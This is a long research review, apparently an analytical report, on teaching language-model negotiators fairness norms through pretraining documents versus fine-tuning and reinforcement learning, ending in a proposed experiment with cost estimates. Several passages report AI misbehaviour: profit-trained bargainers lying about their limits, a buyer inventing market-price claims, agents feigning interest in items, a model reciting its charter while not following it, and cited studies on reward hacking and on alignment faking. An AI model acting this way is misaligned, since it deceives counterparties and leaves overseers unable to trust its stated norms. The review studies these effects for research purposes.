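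A second experiment showed that fine-tuning on some rules can weaken others. The team invented a programming language, "Python 4", and wrote documents describing its rules. They then fine-tuned models on solved coding problems that used four of the rules and avoided four others. The table shows how often models used the four avoided rules in tests designed to require them.

| Model and document tokens | Before fine-tuning | After the smaller set (256 examples) | After the larger set (1,024 examples) |
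| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 12B, 22 million | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 56 million | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 200 million | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The models used the missing rules less as they trained on more code that left them out, even though no example presented those rules as wrong. Kutasov and colleagues had expected training on part of a character described in documents to bring out the rest, but here it had the opposite effect. Similarly, fine-tuning on deals in which neither side has an outside option could weaken what a model had learned from documents about outside options, even if every deal was consistent with the norm.

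This loss didn't show up in task performance. After fine-tuning, the models solved more problems, including those whose reference solutions used the missing rules, because they found other ways to write the code. Similarly, more 60/40 deals wouldn't necessarily mean that a model is applying the Nash solution, since it may have reached the same split by haggling.

### Reinforcement learning

The documents had a weaker effect when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the third stage. This may be partly because, for this test, they added the weight changes from the documents to a finished assistant, Gemma 4 26B, instead of taking one model through all three stages. Even with ordinary fine-tuning on neutral examples, this model followed the charter only 40% of the time with the weight changes from the charter documents, compared with 20% for the control.

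Reinforcement learning did not erase everything the model had learned from the documents. In a Python 4 run with a reasoning model, use of the rules missing from the training problems rose during reinforcement learning and levelled off at around 20%, while use of the practised rules passed 70%. The model used few of the rules of either kind before reinforcement learning began, so there was less learned behaviour to erase than in the earlier runs.

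None of this training rewarded breaking the charter. The dispatcher earned its reward on cases where the two rules agreed, and OpenAI found that documents had little lasting effect even though its reinforcement learning used unrelated problems. Rewarding a negotiator for profit would put more direct pressure on a fairness norm, because breaking the norm would often earn a higher reward.

### Reciting the charter without following it

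Baines and colleagues also compared what two versions of GLM-4.5-Air could say about the charter. Both had trained on charter documents. One then trained only on neutral examples and followed the charter 90% of the time. The other's later training included the 2% of profit examples, and it followed the charter 13% of the time.

The two models behaved almost identically in conversation. They did about equally well on a multiple-choice quiz about the seven rules, and they listed the charter's criteria about equally often when asked how they would pick a crew. They applied the rules at similar rates to unrelated questions, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses. They also gave similar answers to general questions in which a rule conflicted with profit. In one, a buyer has cancelled a supplier's orders twice and owes that supplier the next order under a fairness policy,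 but another supplier is cheaper.

So the contrary examples changed how the model acted as a dispatcher but not how it described the charter. Likewise, a negotiating agent could stop putting fairness before profit when it bargains, yet still say that fairness comes first when asked.

Other beliefs taught through documents have also failed to change behaviour as intended. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They wanted to keep a model that learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned in other ways, but the documents did not prevent this wider misalignment.

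It was also hard to get the dispatcher to use what it knew about the charter. Baines and colleagues added reminders to the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's prompt at test time. Telling the model to act as an AI dispatcher, or to follow the charter without describing its rules, made no significant difference. Only a full description of the rules made the model follow the charter more. An owner who wants a negotiating agent to count outside options may therefore have to write out how to calculate the split, even if the agent can already explain the rule.

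## Training models to negotiate directly

A developer can also skip the documents and train a model directly on negotiations, as several 2026 studies did with open models. This training changed opening offers, concessions and prices much more directly than documents are likely to. But models rewarded for their own profit often gained at the other side's expense, and in one study they also became less honest. A company might train its negotiating agent this way whatever documents the model had already seen, so these studies also show the kind of training that a norm taught through documents would have to persist through.

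### Haggling over a $275 item

In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained Qwen3-4B in six kinds of negotiation, using a method they call SocialRL. In one episode, the model played a buyer hoping to pay $209 for a second-hand item listed at $275. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, refused $250, and bought the item for $190.

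Two kinds of training produced this change. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict what the buyer says next in example negotiations. If the buyers in the examples open far below the listed price, the model learns to do the same, whether or not those openings led to good deals.

In reinforcement learning, the model plays out whole negotiations and gets a score at the end of each one. Here the score is the share of the $66 between the listed price and the target that the buyer saves:

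(275 − price) / (275 − 209),

limited to between 0 and 1. Paying $275 scores 0, paying $242 scores 0.5, and paying $209 or less scores 1. Suppose four attempts end at $275, $242, $209 and no deal. Their scores are 0, 0.5, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.375. Training makes the buyer's messages in the $209 attempt much more likely and those in the $242 attempt slightly more likely, and it makes the messages in the other two attempts less likely. Most of the studies in this section compare attempts in this way, while SocialRL compares each score with a prediction from a second model.

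Hua and colleagues report the buyers' average offers relative to the target and the listed price. Converted to this item, they are:

| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 |
| After both kinds of training | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 |

The concession rate alone would be misleading here. By the fourth offer, the untrained buyer had given up 43% of the saving it first asked for, and the fully trained buyer had given up 60%. But the trained buyer had opened so low that its fourth offer was still $29 better for its owner than the untrained buyer's.

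Reinforcement learning alone didn't work in this setting. The untrained model opened below its target in only 3% of games, so there were few good openings to reinforce. Fine-tuning on examples raised the share to 71%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 78%. Documents about bargaining might replace the examples by making such openings a little more common, but nobody seems to have tried this.

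Imitation can also make a model concede too much. In a game about dividing camping supplies, the untrained model did this in 17% of games. Fine-tuning on examples raised the rate to 29%, while reinforcement learning without the examples lowered it to 14%.

### How the reward treats a failed negotiation

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues found a different split between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. They had DeepSeek-R1 negotiate against itself, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the transcripts, and then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. They tested each version as buyer and seller in 400 cases where both sides could gain from a deal and 400 where no price suited both.

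Imitation made the models more selective. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B buyer's share of the surplus rose from 22% to 41% in the deals it closed, but the 14B seller's agreement rate fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes, lowering the buyer's share to 20% and raising the seller's agreement rate to 99%. After both stages, most results were within about 2 points of those of the untrained models.

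The more selective seller was probably worse for its owner. The untrained 14B seller closed 97% of its negotiations and kept 39% of the surplus in those deals, or about 38% averaged over all negotiations. After imitation, sellers kept between 51% and 68% of the surplus in the deals they closed, depending on the price of the item. Even at 68%, a seller that closes only 49% of its negotiations averages about 34%.

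Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for the second-stage results. A model received its share of the surplus for a profitable deal and nothing for either walking away or accepting a loss, so it had no incentive to refuse a bad deal. When no price suited both sides, the 8B seller accepted a losing deal from o3-mini 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller almost never did so at any stage.

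This explains the losing deals better than it explains the buyer's smaller share. A buyer that keeps 41% earns a higher reward than one that keeps 20%, as long as the deal closes. Another possible reason is that up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points were for using the tools correctly and making consistent offers, which may be easier in a short negotiation.

Reinforcement learning can make a model bargain harder. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen buyer with a reward that is negative for a deal above its budget and zero for walking away. Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. In the first dozen rounds of training it learned to open much lower, and many negotiations then ended in deadlock. Later it learned to support its low offers with persuasion and began closing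 deals again. By the end, it captured more surplus than models over ten times its size.

Tabacof and Joglekar instead gave their sellers a penalty for failing to agree. The three rewards would teach different responses to a bad final offer:

| Reward | No deal | Deal worse than no deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bergemann and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 | Negative |
| Tabacof and Joglekar | −0.3 | Cannot occur, because sellers have no outside option |

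Suppose B makes A a final offer of 15 out of 100, and A would get 20 without a deal. Under the first reward, A scores zero whether it accepts or refuses. Under the second, it scores higher by refusing. Under the third, it scores 0.15 for accepting and −0.3 for refusing, so it would learn to take the 15. The third reward makes sense for sellers with no alternative, but a company that reused it for an agent with other buyers would train the agent to accept deals worth less than its alternatives.

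### What a soft negotiator costs its owner

Bergemann and colleagues had five leading models of 2025 negotiate with each other 15,000 times. The buyer that conceded fastest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got the smallest share of the surplus, 24.3%, and closed the fewest deals, 86.4% of those that could have benefited both sides. The buyer that conceded slowest, OpenAI's o3, got 47.2% of the surplus and closed 98.0% of these deals.

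When buying, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded 67% of the gap between its last offer and its limit each round, while o3 conceded 47%. A buyer with a limit of $100 that starts at $60 would offer $87 and then $96 at the faster rate, leaving only $4 to concede. At the slower rate, it would offer $79 and then $89.

If the buyer's and seller's limits are $100 apart, these results are worth about $21 per negotiation to the Gemini buyer's owner and $46 to the o3 buyer's owner, counting failed negotiations as zero. The comparison covers only five models, so other differences between them could explain part of the gap. The instructions given to all five also recommended ambitious opening offers and gradual concessions, so the results don't show how the models bargain by default.

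A seller can concede quickly and still do well. As a seller, o3 conceded faster than any other model, but it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It kept 77% of the surplus, more than any other seller. Training a model only to concede more slowly could therefore have a very different effect from also training it to change its opening offers.

Hua and colleagues found an even more expensive habit in a simulated marketplace, where the untrained buyer opened at 96% of the most it was allowed to pay. It revealed that limit or mentioned a budget constraint in 62% of its opening messages, and it captured 17% of the available surplus. After training, it opened at 36% of its limit, almost never revealed the limit, and captured 84% of the surplus.

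### Better prices and less honesty

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether training a model for profit changes its honesty. A buyer and a seller each send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the paper's example, the seller could sell a bag of rice elsewhere for $1 and the buyer could buy one elsewhere for $2, so both benefit from any price in between, and $1.50 divides the gain equally.

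Qwen3-8B was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for its own share of the gain. Some versions trained as the buyer and others as the seller, each against an untrained opponent. The training used two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each update in different ways. GPT-5.2 then rated how truthful each party had been about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness.

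In the situation it had trained for, the trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, or 45 cents in the rice example. Its honesty score fell by about 0.35. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO, and their honesty scores fell by 0.44 and 0.72 respectively. The training neither rewarded nor penalised lying.

With the CISPO seller, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit. In the rice example, the buyer would pay about 2 cents more than it would elsewhere. This is partly because the untrained buyer accepted prices above its limit, even though it had been given that limit. The seller's deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower than before training.

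The price changes don't depend on GPT-5.2's judgement, but the honesty scores do. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments almost identically but gave different absolute scores. For the human check, one author rated only 20 negotiations. Untrained models weren't very honest either. Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when they knew more than the other side.

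Removing the messages showed that the trained buyer and seller had learned different methods. When the agents could exchange only prices, the buyer's advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on the buyer's messages. The seller still got higher prices but reached a deal in only 2.5% of negotiations, down from 63% with messages.

In a third version, one model learned both roles by playing against itself. It became more aggressive as seller than as buyer, so the two sides did not balance out near an equal split. In one condition with CISPO, the seller's average gain rose by 15% of the surplus while the buyer's fell by 22%. The buyer lost more than the seller gained because higher prices came with more failed negotiations, and the total gain fell from 90% of the surplus to 83%.

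SocialRL also produced some dishonesty. Before training, 4% of the second-hand buyer's messages referred to market prices. After supervised fine-tuning, 30% did, although the buyer had no information about other prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge as a flaw that some of these references were invented. The model picked up the habit by imitating examples, before it was rewarded for profit. A developer therefore can't avoid the problem just by using examples instead of rewards, and would have to check the examples for claims the negotiator couldn't have known to be true.

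### Who pays for a seller's gain

A seller can earn more at the buyer's expense or by finding a contract that suits both better. Tabacof and Joglekar could distinguish these two sources of gain because their contracts included both terms such as price, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and terms that the two sides may value differently.

The researchers trained four sizes of Gemma 4 as sellers and tested them against buyers that weren't used in training. The table shows how results changed for the two largest sellers, on the 0-to-1 scale described earlier, in negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model.

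| Seller and learning rate | Seller's gain | Buyer's change | Combined change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 billion parameters, standard | 0.065 | −0.057 | 0.008 |
| 31 billion parameters, standard | 0.078 | −0.072 | 0.005 |
| 12 billion parameters, tripled | 0.077 | −0.042 | 0.035 |
| 31 billion parameters, tripled | 0.080 | −0.039 | 0.042 |

The buyer's loss was about nine-tenths of the seller's gain at the standard learning rate and about half at the tripled rate, with the pair gaining overall at the tripled rate. Both versions used the same reward, which counted only the seller's result, so such a reward doesn't determine how much the other side loses. The team trained each version only once and chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it isn't clear that a higher learning rate would reliably be better for buyers.

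The smallest seller, trained at ten times the standard rate, gained 0.105 in the deals it closed, and its buyers lost the same amount. Most of its overall improvement came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same model family as the buyers it had trained against. It also put fragments of computer code in 92% of its messages, but a developer who looked only at the average score would have seen only an improvement.

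The two largest sellers at the tripled rate learned to propose most of the contract in their first message. They would have scored about 0.75 if the buyer had accepted these openings unchanged. They settled for about 0.13 less, giving up roughly a sixth of their opening demand.

### Rewards that count both sides

A developer who cares about fairness could change what the reward counts. In the earlier example, A and B divide 100 and A gets 20 without a deal. Three possible rewards for A are its own gain over having no deal, the total both sides receive, and the product of their gains:

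| Outcome | A's own gain | Total received | Product of gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 90, B 10 | 70 | 100 | 700 |
| A 60, B 40 | 40 | 100 | 1,600 |
| A 30, B 70 | 10 | 100 | 700 |
| No deal | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Rewarding A's own gain favours the most unequal deal B will accept. Rewarding the total favours any deal over none, so it would even train A to accept 15. Only rewarding the product favours 60/40. None of the studies described here rewarded a language model for that product, though several used rewards that partly accounted for the other side.

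*Prosocial or Selfish?* (2018), an early study of contract negotiation, gave an agent the points it earned only if no other contract would have been better overall, and −0.5 otherwise. This discourages wasteful contracts, but among the best contracts, the agent still earns most from the one that favours it.

In *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023), agents whose reward included the partner's result earned more points when negotiating with people than a conventionally trained selfish agent did, and their human partners also earned more. A selfish agent trained against a selfish partner also beat the conventional agent on both measures, because it had learned what happens when nobody concedes. Changing the training partner can therefore help even if the reward stays selfish.

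Language models can also learn from a shared reward. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had models divide items with copies of themselves under cooperative, competitive and mixed objectives, and repeatedly fine-tuned them on selected games. Scores with copies rose 14- to 17-fold. With people, the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as high as the originals, improving at both cooperation and competition. Gains this large suggest that the original models could barely play the game, so part of the improvement was probably in basic competence.

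A model trained to share could still be easy to exploit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, looked for a way to prevent this. In one of their games, two players request items at the same time, and if they request more than there are, the items are split in proportion to their requests. Suppose players A and B are dividing ten hats and ten books. Hats are worth 10 each to A and 1 each to B, and books are the reverse. If each player asks only for the items it values more, both earn 100. If A asks for everything while B asks only for books, A earns 105 and B earns 50. If both ask for everything, each earns 55.

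Ordinary reinforcement learning on each player's own reward taught the models to play greedily in all three of the team's games. The team then used Advantage Alignment, which reinforces a player's actions that help the other player if the first player has recently done better than expected, and discourages those actions if it has done worse. The model learns to cooperate with a partner who cooperates and to stop when the partner takes advantage. The resulting models earned more together than the greedy ones and mostly resisted exploitation.

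Advantage Alignment needs both players' rewards during training but not afterwards, so a developer could use it in simulation and then deploy the model against strangers. But it doesn't determine which of two fair rules to use. If player B asks for an equal split and player A wants the Nash solution, B's demand makes A worse off than A expected, and A might mistake this for greed and punish B. The norm-adaptive agents described earlier avoid this by checking whether the other side is following a different acceptable rule.

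SocialRL uses fairness in a more limited way. In its games with several items or terms, the reward still rises with the model's own result, but most steeply around a reference deal that is fair and efficient. If that deal gives the model half of its maximum points, improving from 50% to 60% adds 0.14 to the reward, while going from 90% to 100% adds 0.05. This weakens the incentive to push for the last few points, but leaving them to the other side never increases the model's reward.

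Human approval isn't a substitute for a fairness reward either. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) fits a score to people's choices between pairs of negotiations. The score combines the buyer's saving, how far the seller came down, and how closely the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. It predicted people's choices better than profit did, but it has no term for how well the seller does, and two of its three parts reward lower prices.

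### Direct training compared with documents

In direct training, each practice negotiation ends in an agreed price or no deal, and the developer can reward exactly the split they want. A developer who uses documents has to hope that a description of bargaining changes the model's offers, and then run separate negotiations to find out. A model can easily learn the description without changing its offers, as happened with the model that could recite the charter but didn't follow it.

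But direct training may not transfer far beyond the practised situation. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to haggle over second-hand goods, its score in a similar marketplace rose from 0.17 to 0.49. Training it to schedule meetings lowered its second-hand score from 0.32 to 0.17. Tabacof and Joglekar left used-car sales out of training, and only two of their eight main trained sellers clearly improved there, although other gains may have been missed because there were few tests. Imitation did better in one respect, as the buyers that Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned this way kept a similar share of the surplus on cheap and expensive items, even against an opponent they hadn't practised with. Pretraining documents could describe many more situations than a developer can simulate, but it is uncertain whether a model would act on the descriptions.

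Both methods have side effects. Documents about exploitative people made Qwen deceptive in the fishery, and rewards for profit made a smaller Qwen less honest in bargaining. A developer using rewards can at least add a penalty for the unwanted behaviour. Miceli-Barone and colleagues mention an earlier project that did this for a small bargaining model, using a hand-written detector for falsehoods. Such a detector can check a claim about the seller's cost, which the simulation records, but a vague claim about what similar items usually sell for would be hard to check this way.

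A developer could teach a norm through documents and then train the model to negotiate, but a reward for profit would work against the norm whenever the two conflict. Tabacof and Joglekar used 56 steps at the tripled rate, with 128 negotiations per step, for a total of 7,168 practice negotiations. In the dispatcher experiment, 164 contrary examples were enough to override a norm. Those examples were direct demonstrations, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a norm that costs money would probably not last long under a reward for profit.

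Rewarding the product of both sides' gains would remove much of that conflict. Calculating that reward requires knowing both parties' outside options, which is easy in a simulation where the developer sets them but not in a real negotiation. Documents might be more useful in real negotiations, because they can explain what counts as good evidence of a rival offer and what to propose without such evidence.

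## What a test with negotiation text would need and cost

The experiment would train copies of one model on documents that teach different ways of dividing a surplus, then have the copies negotiate. Nobody appears to have run it, so the design below is a proposal and its costs are estimates.

### How far human negotiations would go

The simplest intervention would be to upweight real negotiations that researchers have already collected. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) collected written dialogues in which two people divide books, hats and balls. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced CraigslistBargain, in which people haggle over second-hand goods. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) contains dialogues in which campers divide food, water and firewood. Heddaya and colleagues provide their spoken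 house-price negotiations on request.

| Dataset | Dialogues | Turns per dialogue | Tokens per turn | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deal or No Deal | 5,808 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 0.29 million |
| CraigslistBargain | 6,682 | 9.2 | 15.5 | 0.95 million |
| CaSiNo | 1,030 | 11.6 | 22 | 0.26 million |
| House prices, spoken | 178 | 42.5 | Not reported | About 0.2 million |

The last total assumes that people spoke for an average of 6.5 minutes at 150 words a minute. Together, the four datasets contain about 1.7 million tokens. OpenAI's trial used 200 times as many, and Tice and colleagues used over 3,000 times as many. If a developer repeated every dialogue four times, the dialogues would still make up only about 0.001% of a 550-billion-token training run.

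That might be enough for a short training run on a finished assistant. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses synthetic documents to expose models that only pretend to be aligned, and typically trained them on two million tokens in about 1,000 documents. In early tests, about one million tokens were enough for models to recall the planted facts well, but recalling a fact about bargaining is much easier than acting on it.

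A model might also learn the wrong habits from human dialogues. Chawla and colleagues showed every participant a video advising them to start with high offers, so upweighting the resulting dialogues could raise a model's opening demands. Lewis and colleagues found that models trained to imitate the dialogues they collected were "overly willing to compromise". The imitating model averaged 4.7 points out of 10 when it negotiated with people, and those people averaged 5.8.

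These datasets are particularly poor for teaching a model about outside options. In three of the four, both sides get the same payoff if they fail to agree, so an equal split and the Nash solution give the same deal whenever the sides are dividing a sum of money. The house buyers and sellers also lost their pay if they revealed their limits.

Much larger records exist. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million negotiations on eBay. At 20 tokens per negotiation, a list of the offers would come to about 500 million tokens, but it wouldn't show why anyone accepted a price or what else they could have bought.

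Paying people for 500 million tokens of new dialogue would cost almost $8 million before bonuses, at the rate Chawla and colleagues paid. They gave each participant $2 plus a bonus, or at least $4 for a dialogue of about 255 tokens.

Rewriting existing dialogues is cheaper. *GNOME* (Deshpande, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to move dialogues to new settings, so that a bike sale became the sale of a Victorian armchair. The model rewrote 1,000 dialogues ten times each, covering 472 subjects. Models trained on the results were better at recognising negotiating tactics in unfamiliar settings. But the rewriting deliberately kept the structure of each dialogue, so it could spread a bargaining habit to more subjects but couldn't add a rule that the original negotiators didn't follow.

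### Writing documents that teach a rule

Most of the text would therefore have to be synthetic. A language model could write transcripts of negotiations, reports on individual cases, or explanations of why a split is fair.

Transcripts show every offer, which makes them the most direct way to teach a concession rate. But they closely resemble fine-tuning examples, so a model trained on them might just imitate them. To test whether descriptions change behaviour, the main collections should contain only case reports and explanations. A separate version of the model can be trained on transcripts.

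A case report might be a trade magazine article about an AI buyer and a supplier. It would give each side's outside option and opening demand, then work through the calculation of the final price. An explanation might be an opinion column on why a party with another offer should get more. In the dispatcher experiment, documents without worked cases were much less effective, so at least half of these documents should include a worked case.

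The collections should be matched so that versions of a document differ only in the rule, as in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues. Their writing instructions also banned phrases of the form "this rather than that". That ban would be useful here too, because an article that defends equal splits by criticizing the use of outside options also teaches a model trained on it about outside options.

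Kumar and colleagues had a language model guess the motive in each of their 53,760 documents without knowing which one was intended, and it was almost never wrong. Bargaining documents allow a stricter check, since a program can recalculate the split from the outside options in the blueprint and reject any document that gives a different split.

The experimenter must decide how the equal-split documents handle an outside option worth more than half the total. Suppose A could get 70 elsewhere and B nothing. An equal split of 100 would give A only 50, so A should refuse, while the Nash solution would give A 85 and B 15, and both would gain. The documents could use only outside options below 50 to keep the two rules comparable. The experimenter could then test higher ones separately to see how each model extends its rule.

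### Six versions of one model

The experiment could start from a base model with about 30 billion parameters. Much smaller models might be unable to use outside options at all, whatever they had read. It would compare six versions:

| Version | What the added text contains |
| --- | --- |
| Equal split | Both sides receive the same amount |
| Outside options | Both sides gain the same amount compared with no deal |
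| Hard bargaining | The AI takes as much as the other side will accept, but doesn't lie |
| Neutral negotiation | Negotiations described without offers, concessions or results |
| Web text | Ordinary web text and nothing else |
| Transcripts | Example negotiations that follow the outside-option rule |

The first four versions would each get continued pretraining on a billion tokens, half from the documents and half from the web. If each document appears four times in training, a collection needs 125 million unique tokens, or roughly 100,000 documents.

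The neutral version controls for reading about negotiation at all, and the web-text version controls for extra training. The hard-bargaining documents leave out lying so that any increase in lying would be a side effect of the rule, not something the model learned directly from the documents.

The transcript version would skip continued pretraining and instead process an extra billion tokens during post-training, to keep computation equal. It would probably be trained to predict fewer of those tokens, though, because fine-tuning usually covers only the assistant's turns. A few hundred good examples might be enough, so a much smaller set would also be worth testing.

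Each version needs at least three training runs, so that one unusual run, like the one in Kumar and colleagues' dictator game, doesn't look like an effect of the documents.

### Measuring the rule

To tell the rules apart, the experimenter could vary the outside options and record how A's demand changes. If A can get *p* elsewhere and B can get *q*, the Nash solution gives A

(100 + *p* − *q*) / 2.

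Each extra point in A's outside option should therefore raise its demand by half a point. The other rules predict different changes:

| Rule | One more point for A without a deal | One more point for B without a deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal split | No change | No change |
| Outside options | A asks for 0.5 more | A asks for 0.5 less |
| Hard bargaining, if A knows B's outside option | No change | A asks for 1 less |

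A model that had simply become more generous would ask for less everywhere, without following any of these patterns.

To measure concessions, the experimenter needs an unambiguous record of offers. Bergemann and colleagues had models submit offers through one tool and send messages through another, so a price mentioned in conversation never counted as an offer. They measured each concession as a share of the gap between the party's previous offer and its limit, which can make equal concessions appear to grow. Suppose A's limit is 20 because it can get that much elsewhere, and it opens at 80, then moves to 70 and 60. A concedes 12.5% of its opening demand each time, but by their measure it concedes 17% and then 20%.

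The measure must also allow for moves in the wrong direction. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o-mini buyer that offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and finally returned to $480.

The agreement rate should cover negotiations where a deal could benefit both sides and ones where it couldn't, as in Bergemann and colleagues' tests. The instructions also shouldn't push the model towards a deal. Tabacof and Joglekar told both sides to converge from the sixteenth turn onwards, and up to a fifth of the untrained models' deals closed from then on.

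Joint surplus is what the two sides gain together compared with no deal. When they divide a fixed sum, the surplus depends only on whether they agree, so the test also needs a game with several items. In the earlier example with ten hats and ten books, splitting both piles equally gives each side 55, but each would get 100 if it took all the items it values more and left the rest. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), models asked for equal quantities of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had a suboptimal outcome. Documents that praise equal splits could make such outcomes more common while making the model look fairer.

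To measure exploitation, each model could face three scripted opponents. One asks for 60 and gives a good reason, such as another offer. Another asks for 80 without giving a reason and never lowers its demand. The third always proposes the midpoint between the two latest demands, a rule that He and colleagues suggest for their negotiating system. Comparing results against the first two would show whether a model concedes only when given a good reason or also gives in to unjustified demands. Opening demands matter most against the third, which gives more to whoever starts higher.

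To measure honesty, a program could check each claim about an outside option against the figure the experimenter set. It could also look for feigned interest, which Lewis and colleagues observed when their reward-trained agents pretended to want a worthless item so they could give it up later. It could check threats too, counting a bluff whenever the model changes an offer it had called final. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, expressions such as "final offer" rose to 13.3% of the second-hand buyer's messages after reinforcement learning.

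General benchmarks should cover knowledge, reasoning and the ability to keep track of a long conversation. Testing in the nine simulated markets from Oh and colleagues, which include monopolies and payment by instalments, could show whether a rule extends to settings the documents never mention.

The number of negotiations depends on the size of the effect. In Heddaya and colleagues' spoken negotiations, the standard deviation of prices was $3,100, or 31% of the surplus. If models vary as much, the standard formula for comparing two averages gives

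2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (31 / *d*)²

negotiations per version, where *d* is the difference to detect in percentage points. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. The 10-point gap between 50/50 and 60/40 would take about 150 negotiations, a 5-point gap about 600, and a 2-point gap almost 3,800. These extra negotiations make the estimate for one trained model more precise, but they can't replace extra training runs.

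### Testing at three points

The experimenter should test each model before post-training, after it, and after training for profit.

A base model can't reliably play an assistant, so the experimenter could borrow the unfinished lines that Shapira and colleagues used and have the model complete A's demand. Their bargaining game has 384 combinations of stakes, delay costs, messages and other settings, but no outside options, which the experimenter would need to add. The later tests should include the same text format, because otherwise a change caused by the format could look like one caused by post-training.

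Post-training should use ordinary conversations, with negotiation examples only in the transcript version.

In the last stage, every version would practise against the same opponent and earn a reward based on how much better it did than it would have with no deal. Testing only at the end could miss a norm that lasted for a while and then faded. The experimenter could test the models at regular intervals and report how many practice negotiations it took to halve the difference between two versions. A developer could compare that number with the amount of training it plans to do.

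### Working out the cost

Training a model takes roughly

6 × parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations. For the models that Tice and colleagues trained, this is 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²². Each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, which works out to about 316 trillion operations per second. This is around a third of the chip's rated maximum, a plausible speed for a large training run.

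GPU time is proportional to the number of tokens, so processing an extra 1%, or 5.5 billion tokens, takes about 200 H100-hours. A billion tokens of continued pretraining takes 20,000 / 550, or about 36 H100-hours. Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the extra 1% would cost about $600 and the continued pretraining about $110.

The $600 figure applies only to a developer who is already paying for the rest of the run. Comparing six versions from the start of pretraining would take six full runs, or 120,000 hours and $360,000, even with only one run per version. If the documents were added at midtraining, the versions could share a single pretraining run, but each would still need about 1,800 hours of separate training. The proposed experiment therefore uses continued pretraining, even though it can't show whether adding the documents earlier would have a deeper effect.

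A 30-billion-parameter model needs about 4.3 times as much computation per token as Tice and colleagues' models. Continued pretraining would take about 160 hours per model, and fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of ordinary conversations would take about 630 hours. Most of the computing budget would therefore go to testing whether the effect lasts through post-training.

| Item | Main assumptions | Cost |
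| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing five collections | 125 million different tokens each, written and revised once | $2,000 to $15,000 |
| Training 18 models | 790 H100-hours each | $43,000 |
| Training for profit | 7,168 practice negotiations and 100 H100-hours per model | $8,000 |
| Evaluation | 6,000 negotiations per model at each of three points | $6,500 |
| Staff | Two researchers for six months | $200,000 |

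The writing costs are based on prices that Bergemann and colleagues list, from $1.10 per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to $8 for GPT-4.1. They assume two output tokens and four input tokens for each token of finished text. The evaluation figure assumes that an opponent run on GPT-4.1 costs 2 cents per negotiation. Staff costs are a guess, but they would probably be the largest expense under any reasonable assumptions. Google DeepMind's team spent many weeks on midtraining before anything worked, and a similar delay here would cost more than writing all the documents.

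A pilot would be much cheaper. Training a 30-billion-parameter assistant on two million tokens, as in *Propensities Please*, would take about 20 minutes on one H100. A team could try all six versions in an afternoon and check whether the models' demands change with their outside options. If they didn't, the team could improve the documents before paying for the full experiment. But a pilot that found no effect wouldn't rule out that far more text, added earlier in training, would have one.

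### Cheaper methods and who can use them

For comparison, the dispatcher's 8,192 fine-tuning examples came to about 9 million tokens. Fine-tuning the same 30-billion-parameter model on that many tokens would take less than two hours. A prompt needs no training. At GPT-4.1's input price of $2 per million tokens, 200 tokens of instructions that the model processes again for each of ten messages would cost 0.4 cents per negotiation, or $4,000 for a million negotiations.

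| Method | Who can use it | Computing cost for a 30-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents in pretraining or midtraining | The model's developer | 870 H100-hours for 5.5 billion extra tokens |
| Continued pretraining | The developer, or anyone who has the weights | 160 H100-hours for a billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone who has the weights, and customers if the developer offers it | 1.4 H100-hours for 8,192 examples |
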